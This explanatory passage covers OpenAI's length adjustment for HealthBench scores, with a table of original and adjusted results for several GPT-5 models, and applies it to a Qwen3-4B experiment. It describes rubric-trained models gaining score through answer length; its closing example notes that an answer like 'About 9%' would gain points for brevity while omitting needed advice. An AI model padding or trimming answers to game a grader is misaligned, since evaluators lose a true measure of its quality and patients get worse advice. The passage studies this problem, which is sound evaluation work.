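In 2026, OpenAI began adjusting its reported HealthBench scores for answer length because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI makes no adjustment when a model's answers average 2,000 characters. For each additional 500 characters, it subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench and 3.92 on the benchmark's hard subset, and it adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. OpenAI estimated these rates by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity.

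| Model | Average length in characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest original score and the lowest length-adjusted one. Some models that write shorter responses score higher after the adjustment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Instant's responses average 1,724 characters and that adjusting for length raises its score from 47.9 to 49.6.

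On the physicians' general criteria, the penalty is only 0.20 points per 500 characters, so extra length earned OpenAI's models very little. But the models already scored about 95 on these criteria and had little left to gain.

The main HealthBench adjustment, if applied to the Qwen3-4B experiment, would take 58 points from the model trained with a weighted sum and 6 from the untrained model, which would then rank higher. The exact figures mean little because OpenAI's rates come from different models with much shorter answers, but length clearly contributed to the original scores.

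A fairer test score doesn't by itself change what training rewards. The rubric-trained models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* already lost reward for answers over 4,096 tokens, but an 11,700-character answer is usually under that limit. A stricter penalty would shorten answers without ensuring that they contain the right decision. For example, the eight-character answer "About 9%" would gain almost 12 points for brevity on HealthBench's scale, even though it omits the advice to have another test.
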